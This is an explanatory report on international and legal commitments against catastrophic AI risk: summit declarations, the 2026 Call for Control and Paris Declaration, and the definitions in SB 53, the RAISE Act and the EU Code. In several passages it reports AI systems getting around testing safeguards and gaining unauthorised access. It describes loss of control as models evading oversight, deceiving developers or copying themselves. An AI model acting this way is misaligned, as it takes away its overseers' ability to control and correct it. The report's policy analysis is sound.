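# International Commitments to Early Preventive Measures Against Catastrophic Risks from Advanced AI

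## What has been agreed so far, and by whom

International commitments on catastrophic AI risk are public promises by governments and AI companies to act before harm occurs by testing models, reporting dangers and holding back systems that are too risky. They concern frontier AI models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments began making such promises together in November 2023, at a summit in England, and by the autumn of 2026 new texts were appearing every few weeks. Nearly all of them are voluntary. A state or company that breaks a voluntary promise faces political or commercial consequences but no court action.

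Training a frontier model takes so much computing power and money that only a few companies can do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States lead the field, DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the strongest developers in China, and Mistral in France is the best-known European one. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'* (2026) that the developers "are basically concentrated in two countries", which leaves the others with a lot of questions. A long list of signatories can therefore mean less than it seems to, because governments without a frontier developer can promise to monitor, test and prepare, but the legal power to stop a training run lies mostly with the US and Chinese governments.

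Governments that want to assess AI models themselves often set up an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The institutes and offices of nine countries and the European Commission formed a network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations, and most of them have no power to block a model's release. China was not among the founders. The British institute has since replaced "safety" in its name with "security", the American one has replaced it with "standards", and the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

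### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate on research and to keep meeting, but did not commit to any testing by a given date.

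At the Seoul summit six months later, the firmest promises came from companies. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed one declaration, and ministers of 27 countries and the EU, but not China, signed a second. Sixteen AI companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework stating which dangers it tests for, what thresholds lead it to act, and what it does when they are reached. A few companies already had such a framework.

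The Bletchley and Seoul summits had largely dealt with risk, and Computer Weekly noted that both had been criticised for a lack of inclusivity. The Paris summit of February 2025, organised jointly by France and India, changed direction. It drew in far more countries and asked them to endorse "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) reported 58 signatories, including China and India.

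The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Britain thought the text offered too little. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* quotes a government spokesman who said that Britain agreed with much of it but that it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and a serious treatment of national security.

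Eighty-eight countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration from India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026. This time both countries joined, as did China. The declaration's initiatives were voluntary and mostly concerned wider access to AI and its uses, which is probably why so many governments could sign.

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess the state of research and report to governments without prescribing policy. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist. The panel published a report just before the first Dialogue, a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society that opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran ambassador who chaired the Dialogue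 with Tammsaar, called it the first UN platform for discussing AI governance. Delegates exchange views and the chairs write a summary, but delegates do not sign commitments.

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland, with colleagues from eighteen other countries and the European Commission, issued a one-page appeal titled *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They asked companies to test models before release and have them evaluated externally, governments to set common standards and share incident reports, and UN member states to explore creating an international institution.

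The Call has gained signatories since its launch. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day after the launch, and by 20 November there were 32 states plus the Commission, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). The United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France were among the countries that had not signed in the first days, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, which cautioned against reading a missing signature as opposition to the principle. This caution proved justified seven weeks later, when France hosted a declaration that builds on the Call and the United Kingdom and Japan signed it.

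The UN Security Council held a meeting on AI on 23 September, the same week as the Call. The Council can bind every UN member through a resolution, but the Paris text of November cites only a meeting. Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) records that during the visit the two countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents.

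The most detailed text of the year followed on 9 November, when President Emmanuel Macron brought together about fifty leaders, executives and researchers, in Paris and by video. The Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands' foreign ministry published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Two weeks later, Macron referred to the text by its French title, the Élysée's *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). All three titles refer to one document, which is separate from the Paris summit statement of 2025.

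The published copies differ in one word. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories see an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The French and Dutch copies add verification, meaning ways to check that another party is keeping its commitments without relying on its assurances. Verification is the hardest of the four to agree on, and a government that wanted to avoid it could cite the Canadian copy.

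The number of signatories has moved too:

- On 9 November Canada listed six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, one of them Bengio's LawZero.
- On 10 November the Dutch list had nine countries, with Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom as the additions, and nine companies. Sakana AI, a Japanese developer on the Canadian list, was missing.
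- On 20 November the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, spoke of 17 states and 10 AI developers.
- On 23 November Macron gave 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

The last two figures may not conflict. One more country could have joined over the weekend, or one country could have two signing leaders, as Finland does on the September Call. The missing signatories are a more significant gap. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States had not, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

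The signatories in Paris said they were building on the Call, the Security Council meeting, the Seoul company commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process and a G7 meeting on AI at Evian under the French presidency.

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the last event of the year, the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, on 23 November. The organisers planned no negotiated outcome. The summit issued a Call to Action for governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, also asked for a global framework.

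| Date | Text or event | Signed or took part | Stayed out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Most smaller states | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Seoul Declaration; Seoul ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU; 27 countries and the EU | China | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | DeepSeek, among others | Voluntary company pledge |
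| Sept 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention (opened for signature) | US, UK and EU among the first signatories | China | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | 58 countries, including China and India | US, UK | Voluntary |
| Feb 2026 | New Delhi declaration | 88 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI power | Voluntary |
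| July 2026 | UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | Open to all UN members | – | Discussion only |
| 21 Sept 2026 | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 20 countries and the European Commission; 32 and the Commission by 20 Nov | At launch: US, China, India, Japan, South Korea, UK, France | Voluntary appeal |
| 23 Sept 2026 | UN Security Council meeting on AI | Council members | – | A meeting; the Paris text cites no resolution |
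| 23–25 Sept 2026 | US–China AI dialogue and incident channel | US, China | All others | Political understanding |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Paris Declaration ("Paris Call") | 6 countries and 10 companies; 18 leaders and 11 companies by 23 Nov | At launch: US, China, Google, Meta | Voluntary |
| 23 Nov 2026 | Bridgetown summit | About 150 participants expected | – | Call to action, not negotiated |

### How to read the verbs

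Diplomats negotiate verbs at length because the choice of verb determines whether anyone can later accuse a government of breaking its word. The Paris Declaration contains good examples of three common verbs, and the September Call contains an example of a fourth.

*Recognise* is the weakest verb. In Paris "policy makers recognize the need to ensure that legal frameworks clarify responsibilities" when AI causes large-scale damage. A government can go ten years without passing a liability law and still keep to this, as long as it does not deny the need. The sentence still has some use, because an opposition politician can quote it to a minister who argues that no such law is necessary.

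The Paris text does not call for anyone else to act. In the September text, leaders call for companies to develop safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", but no company signed it. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only a legislature can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not promise to propose a law. A signatory could go against the Call by opposing such testing at home, but hardly by doing nothing.

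The Paris signatories see value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, and what its scope could be", for reporting serious incidents. A single meeting of officials would satisfy a commitment to explore, even if they concluded that no mechanism would help. Strictly, the governments did not commit even to that, because they only "recognize the value of" exploring. Similarly, leaders in the September Call ask UN members to "explore creating" an international institution.

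"Policy makers commit to offer secure and confidential channels" through which whistleblowers can raise concerns about systemic risks without retaliation. The word "commit" makes this a promise that a signatory can break. A government would break it if an engineer in its country who learned of a grave danger in a model had no public office that would take a confidential report, or if the employer could lawfully dismiss the engineer for making one. An outsider can check this by reading the country's laws and testing whether the reporting channel works.

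Some commitments in the Paris Declaration still leave room for inaction. The signatories promise strict compliance with "rigorous safety standards", but only those that each country's competent authorities have set or accepted, so the promise requires nothing where no such standards exist. Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", but the text doesn't say who decides what is appropriate. No commitment has a deadline, so a government without a whistleblower channel can say for years that it is working on one. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, told Stanciuc's outlet that the text lacks teeth, and on the wording alone that is hard to dispute. The declaration does contain a fair number of sentences that specify who will do what, while the Bletchley Declaration had very few.

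### Declaration, pledge, understanding or treaty

Most of these texts are *declarations* by several governments. No parliament has to approve a declaration, so leaders can sign on the day and others can join by sending a letter. It gives officials in different countries shared terms and an agreed list of problems, which often reappear in national laws. But the next government can drop it without any procedure.

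A *company pledge* directly commits the people who control the models. It can also cover firms whose governments decline to commit. The United States did not sign in Paris, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, and their promises cover models they build in America. But signing is voluntary, so a careful firm may have to compete with one that did not sign. Google and Meta signed in Seoul in 2024 but were missing from the lists in Paris. A pledge also lasts only as long as management supports it.

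A *bilateral understanding* needs only two parties, which is its main attraction when two countries hold most of the capability and do not trust larger meetings. It can deal with matters that neither side would discuss in front of a hundred others. Xi and Trump reached an arrangement of this kind in September. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a looser example that covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

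The US–China case also shows what can go wrong when each side publishes its own account. Xinhua's list has a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" whose next exchange "will occur in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House also said that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Xinhua's eight items include no such agreement. This disagreement about a name is harmless, but similar looseness about what counts as an incident would be harmful.

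A *treaty* is the only one of the four that creates duties in international law. It still binds a state after a change of government unless the state formally withdraws, and a country usually has to bring its own law into line before ratifying. One example is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and countries outside Europe can join the convention. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, Norway and Israel signed that day, and Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

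The convention enters into force only after five parties, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it, and it then binds only those that have ratified. A year after it opened for signature, it still had fewer than five ratifications.

The convention's scope is also poorly suited to catastrophic risk. Parties must ensure that AI systems used by public authorities, and by companies acting for them, respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and they must have procedures for assessing and reducing risks. For other companies, a state may either apply the convention's duties or take "other appropriate measures". The convention excludes national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect their national security, and largely exempts research and development on systems not yet in use. If a company found in internal tests that its unreleased model could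 help design a pathogen, nothing in the convention would plainly oblige its government to act, because the model would still be in development. Governments must consider whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban, but each decides for itself.

The negotiators were probably being careful, since officials tend to write narrower promises when they know those promises will bind their country. Choosing a declaration over a treaty partly means accepting a weaker duty in order to cover a larger matter.

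### A small group first, or everyone at once

A small group can move as fast as its most willing members. Norway and Finland had the support of twenty countries for the Call on its first day, and of another dozen within two months. By contrast, UN members agreed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024, and the first Dialogue met 22 months later, which is a long time when developers release stronger models several times a year. A small group can also include companies as signatories, as Macron did.

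If the group has a large enough market, it may be able to put pressure on outsiders too. Macron argued in his message to Bridgetown that agreeing to the principles of the Paris text should be a condition for access to markets. For example, if France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom let only signatories sell frontier models to their citizens, Google would have to sign or lose those customers, whatever the American government thought. Nothing in the Declaration itself is nearly as forceful. The plan would also conflict with the American position. In February 2025, Computer Weekly reported, Vance said that the Trump administration was "troubled" by foreign governments that considered "tightening the screws on US tech companies", and that America would not accept it. France would also need the rest of the EU to agree, because EU members make their market rules together.

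The main objection to the small groups is about who belongs to them. Negotiators agreed on the September and November texts quickly, partly because the two governments with the most to give up took no part in the negotiations.

The first argument for the UN is that it gives a say to countries that have none elsewhere. Before Bridgetown, Gill said that a few places develop the models while "the risk can travel anywhere". He cited World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. When asked at the summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that a frontier developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off access to the company's models in an emergency.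 Barbados cannot enforce either measure alone, and it was not among the first signatories of the Call or of the Paris Declaration. The UN also includes the two absentees, the United States and China. The United States was to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown, and the organisers expected Chinese experts to attend.

Attending commits a country to little, though, and the United States has been wary of anything at the UN that resembles global governance of AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the scientific panel's members. A text that the United States, China and some 190 other countries can all accept will probably look more like the New Delhi declaration than the Paris one.

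On present evidence, the small groups are more likely to produce specific written promises soon, while the UN is more likely to extend them to countries that could not otherwise test a model at all. The two routes can reinforce each other, and the leaders behind the Call seem to have intended this, since they addressed their third request to the UN's members. Neither route has yet led the American or Chinese government to accept a specific safety duty. The closest thing to one is the two governments' bilateral September understanding, which includes an incident channel.

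At the close of the Bridgetown summit, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral AI risk management framework, with shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent oversight of advanced models. He wants it within a year, or by about November 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Gill had already described it as something countries could use to build their own safety infrastructure: "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation", he said. No member state has accepted the deadline, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to hold them to it.

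## What governments mean by catastrophic risk

Most governments that have signed a text on frontier AI accept that it could do catastrophic harm, but very few have defined the term. The best-known wording is in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration* (2023): "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". *The Bletchley Declaration* gives no probability for this harm, so governments that put the chance at one in five or one in a million could both sign it. Nor does it define how many deaths or how much damage would be catastrophic. The signatories explained their uncertainty by noting that the capabilities behind these risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict".

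Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines risk more carefully, as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. If a regulator simply multiplies the two, a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths are equal risks, because the expected number of deaths is ten in both cases. The Act does not require multiplication, so a regulator may still treat the second as the greater risk. The Bletchley sentence gives a rough idea of severity but no probability, and this vagueness probably helped the United States and China agree to the same declaration.

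### Misuse, loss of control and spreading failures

Official texts describe three sources of catastrophic harm. *Misuse* means that people use a model to attack others, either with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or through computer networks. *Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop it. *Spreading failure* means that a fault in one system causes failures in others that depend on it. For example, if several hundred hospitals relied on one model to calculate drug doses, a bad update could produce the same error in all of them at once, without any misuse or loss of control.

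At Bletchley, governments named intentional misuse and unintended "issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as sources of risk. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about the possibility that frontier systems might amplify disinformation.

Six months later, ministers replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" and were much more specific. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) gives two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The examples are not exhaustive, but they do not include cyberattacks or nuclear weapons.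 The weapons example covers only non-state actors, so it excludes a government that uses AI to design a nerve agent. For that case, the ministers pointed to the existing weapons conventions.

The Paris Declaration of November 2026 covers the widest range of risks of these four texts. Its signatories want to reduce dangerous misuse "including in the cyber and CBRN domains" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and risks from growing autonomy, "including loss of control". According to the copy from the Government of the Netherlands, they also want rapid alert systems to prevent "cascading systemic risks". This is the only reference to spreading failure in the four texts, and the signatories did not explain how it would spread or what it would affect.

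In the September Call for Control, leaders wrote of "serious risks to safety and security" and insisted that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The recent events they cited, such as AI systems getting around testing safeguards, mostly concern control. The call does not mention weapons and at most implies misuse.

People use "loss of control" for anything from present-day risks to existential ones, and for events as different as a model quickly copying itself out of its developer's computers and a gradual loss of human influence (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). Two governments could therefore both promise to prevent loss of control when one means a software agent deleting a company's records and the other means the end of human rule.

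### The definitions in law

Legislators have to be more exact than diplomats, since a company may end up in court over the meaning of a word. California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has the most detailed definition in force. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results in a single incident:

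- more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or
- property worth over $1 billion damaged or lost.

The model must also have done at least one of these things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or acted in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
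- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The list of causes excludes honest errors. If the faulty dosing update in the example above killed 200 patients, the deaths would be four times California's threshold, but the law would not cover them because the error is neither an escape nor one of the listed crimes. The law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model.

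The threshold of 50 people has no scientific basis. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis by the California State Assembly, set it at more than 100. Legislators asked a state department to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but not the definition of "catastrophic risk", so the threshold will stay at 50 until they amend the law.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act set a different threshold for "critical harm", at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New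 York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the old definition with California's almost word for word, so summaries that still give 100 deaths for New York are out of date. Neither state's law counts a fall in the value of shares as property damage.

The EU's term is "systemic risk", which it defines without a numerical threshold. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a copy from before the 2026 amendment of the AI Act, words the definition the same way.

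A definition that broad gives a developer little idea of what to test. The drafters of the EU's code for developers therefore named four risks in an appendix to its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025):

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, which they describe as humans no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
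- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Providers must always assess these four risks and look for others, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others could include major accidents, damage to public mental health or harm to democratic processes. The drafters also said a risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with a model's capabilities or reach, develops faster than anyone can respond, sets off other risks, is hard or impossible to reverse, or lets a few people harm a great many. California has no equivalent of the fourth named risk, manipulation.

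### Thirty deaths and $2 billion

Suppose criminals use a frontier model to find flaws in hospital networks and write the attack code. They lock the records and equipment of 40 hospitals in one night, 30 patients die, and the attack causes $2 billion in losses. Most people would call this a catastrophe. The table shows how the definitions apply to this attack and three variations on it.

| Definition | 30 deaths, $2bn, criminals in charge | Same losses, model left to run alone | 60 deaths, little damage | Near miss, no harm |
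|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | No | Yes, if property damage exceeds $1bn | Only if the model ran alone | The risk counts; usually no reportable incident |
| EU systemic risk | Yes, if the attack needed frontier capabilities | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition | The risk counts |
| Seoul "severe" risks | Not among the examples | Only if the model evaded oversight | Same as for 30 deaths | Same as for 30 deaths |
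| Paris Declaration | Yes, as a serious cyber incident | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a warning sign |
| Bletchley "catastrophic" harm | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined | Undefined |

Under California's law, 30 deaths would not meet the threshold, but another 21 serious injuries would bring the total to 51, which would. Only property damage counts toward the financial threshold, so the $2 billion may not meet it. Ruined equipment counts, and destroyed data probably does too, since the law includes intangible property. The costs of cancelled operations and overtime pay would be difficult to present as property damage.

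Even if the full $2 billion counted, the attack would not meet the causation requirement. A cyberattack qualifies only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight, and here criminals chose the targets and directed the work. If they had given the model a list of hospitals and left it to attack them unsupervised, the same losses would qualify. This distinction is odd, because patients are no safer when a human directs the attack. The legislators may have wanted to separate harm done by AI from harm criminals do with any useful tool, but they did not apply that reasoning to weapons, where expert-level help to a human is enough.

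The rule on shares could also reduce the counted loss in both states. If $1.2 billion of the loss were a fall in the share value of a listed hospital chain, the remaining $800 million would be below the threshold.

The EU's Code covers *enabling* large-scale attacks, including by making them easier for malicious people, so it makes no difference whether a human directs the attack. It is harder to decide whether the attack needed a frontier model. If a two-year-old model could have done the same job, the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. A developer that sells the same model in Europe must assess the same risk there, even though an attack on hospitals in Ohio would hardly affect the EU market.

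With 60 deaths and little damage, the attack meets California's size threshold, so whether it qualifies again depends on who was in charge. It would have fallen short of the threshold of 100 in the earlier Californian draft and the first version of the RAISE Act. For the EU, the increase from 30 to 60 deaths makes the case more serious but doesn't change its category.

In the near miss, the model, running alone, gets into the hospital networks, but a technician disconnects it before any machine stops. A catastrophic risk doesn't require victims, so a developer that could foresee this had a risk to assess beforehand and still has one afterwards. California's "critical safety incident", however, has four forms, three of which require actual harm. The fourth requires a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater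 catastrophic risk. The near miss would therefore count as an incident only if the model had also deceived its developer. If criminals had instead stolen the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and used them in the attack, a single death or injury would be enough to make it an incident.

Under the EU Act, a single death can also count as a "serious incident", as can a breach of European law that protects fundamental rights. If the intruding model had read patients' records, the intrusion might qualify as such a breach even though no patient was hurt. The Code separately uses "near miss" for a serious incident that could have happened but did not. The Paris signatories went further and want to share "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The technician's discovery is plainly such a signal, so the voluntary Paris text covers the near miss more easily than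 the Californian law does, probably because breaking it carries no fine.

### How the main powers describe the danger

President Donald Trump has dismissed the idea that AI threatens humanity. In September 2026, after warnings from two Anthropic researchers, he said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to CNA's *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI* (2026). Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026) reported that he thought the only guardrails needed were a smart president and the United States itself. His priority is to stay ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). A reasonable argument for this position is that nobody can test a prediction of human extinction in advance, while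 falling behind a rival in a military technology is a familiar danger, and a slowdown would also delay AI's benefits. Trump expects AI to bring "more good than bad", as Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*.

The Trump administration takes narrower dangers more seriously. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to certain frontier models before release. The scheme centres on cybersecurity, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy republished from Forbes. In May the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had said that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other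 rogue actors. The administration is mainly concerned about hostile people using powerful AI. It also objects to global bodies setting the rules. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported.

Chinese leaders speak of control more readily. During his visit to Washington in September, Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). According to GCSP, China's AI safety governance framework, which comes from the national standards committee TC260, has a separate tier for the most advanced systems. Chinese standards are also moving towards tests for extreme risks before release. But the principle of human control includes no test of whether it has been met, and it doesn't specify which humans should have control.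 A developer could satisfy it by keeping an engineer on hand to shut the system down, or a government could use it to justify supervising its companies more closely.

The EU is unusual in putting weapons, loss of control over models and fundamental rights under one legal term. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the EU was calling for global rules in the same week that Trump said he had no concerns about extinction. British governments have preferred to describe the risks in terms of security. After the Seoul summit, the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gave biological and chemical weapons as its example of a severe risk. The new name of the UK's AI institute and the country's reasons for not signing the 2025 Paris statement fit that preference.

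Poorer countries worry about catastrophe too. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all signed the Bletchley Declaration. Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories of the Call for Control, and Sierra Leone joined the Paris Declaration. But India and many other states of the Global South also ask who will have access to frontier models and on what terms. The Call for Control addresses that concern by urging stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI". The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026) opens with productivity, factories and small businesses.

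Fixed dollar amounts also create a problem for small states. If a global agreement copied the dollar threshold in California's SB 53, an attack that cost Barbados $900 million would fall below it, although the damage would be enormous for an economy of that size. Negotiators could instead measure losses relative to the size of the affected economy, but developers would then find it harder to know in advance which risks they had to assess.

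### Do the great powers agree on the gravest risks?

According to the GCSP article, the major powers are beginning to agree on four risks that "nobody disputes": cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and autonomous systems that their operators cannot control. The article promotes a forthcoming report that proposes a global compact on the same four risks, so its claim is worth checking against what governments have signed.

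Governments broadly agree that biological and chemical weapons are a catastrophic risk, and none of them gains if a terrorist group can make a pathogen. These weapons appear in the Seoul statement, the Paris Declaration, SB 53 and the EU Code. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expresses concern about biotechnology.

Governments agree almost as widely about cyberattacks, but the agreement is shallower. According to the article, hostile states already use frontier models to automate attacks. The United States and China can easily agree that terrorists should not have such tools, but either would find it much harder to give up using them. The existing definitions avoid this difficulty because the weapons example from Seoul covers only non-state actors and California's definition exempts lawful activity of the federal government.

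Governments agree much less on mass persuasion. It is one of the EU's four named risks, but SB 53 and the Paris Declaration do not mention it. The Seoul ministers listed manipulation only as a way for a model to evade oversight. An American government that objects to foreign regulation of its technology companies is unlikely to accept an international definition of harmful persuasion. It would also have good reason to ask how China might use such a definition.

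The evidence that governments treat loss of control as a catastrophic risk is mixed. Pistillo (2025) points out in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* that it now appears in SB 53, the EU Code and a bill from Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal of the US. Xi talks about human control, and the Chinese and American governments have agreed on a channel for AI incidents. But the American president calls the most extreme version of this danger a hoax, and the GCSP article describes the risk as the most debated of the four.

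The claim is therefore about half right. The powers largely agree that private groups should not get help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks. They have not agreed on manipulation, on how seriously to take loss of control, or on how much harm is catastrophic. An agreed list of dangers would still give the US–China dialogue a useful starting point, although developers in either country could not use it to decide when to stop.

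### The objection about present harms

Some critics think the word "catastrophic" draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. SB 53 gives them a good example. The law firm Goodwin notes in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that the law concentrates on catastrophic risk rather than "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". Ministers and regulators have limited time, and a frontier developer may prefer debating hypothetical pathogens to debating its current products.

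The phrase "single incident" strengthens the objection. If a model's dangerous advice harmed thousands of people one at a time, the total could be far above 50 and still not count, even if advice were on the list of causes. The definition would exclude a slow loss of human influence over important decisions for the same reason.

One reply is that a narrow law leaves other laws in place. New York's legislators wrote that the duties in the RAISE Act add to any others, so victims of discrimination keep the protections they already have. Courts and regulators can also learn from repeated cases of ordinary harm and tighten the rules, but after an engineered epidemic they may not get another chance. Some people who work on present abuses also don't regard the larger danger as a distraction. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote to governments and AI developers in September 2026 about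 "unprecedented risks", according to CNA's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

This answers the complaint about law better than the complaint about attention, because a separate privacy law helps only if someone has the time to pass and enforce it. The EU has dealt with the problem most directly. It requires developers to assess four extreme risks and then look for others, with discrimination, privacy and public mental health among the examples. This makes the list much longer, and a developer can put a lot of work into it without getting any better at spotting a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

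## Deciding whether to act before harm occurs

A government can accept that AI might help someone make a pathogen and still decide to do nothing yet. It might think the chance is too small, expect better evidence in a year or two, or doubt that any available measure would work. The argument for acting sooner has four premises:

1. Some of the possible harm is irreversible.
2. AI capabilities can advance faster than governments make rules.
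3. Evidence strong enough to satisfy everyone may arrive only with the harm.
4. Some preventive measures are cheap relative to the harm.

This argument can work even if a catastrophe is unlikely. But its premises have to hold for the particular measure a government is considering, and they often hold for one measure but not another.

### Testing the four premises

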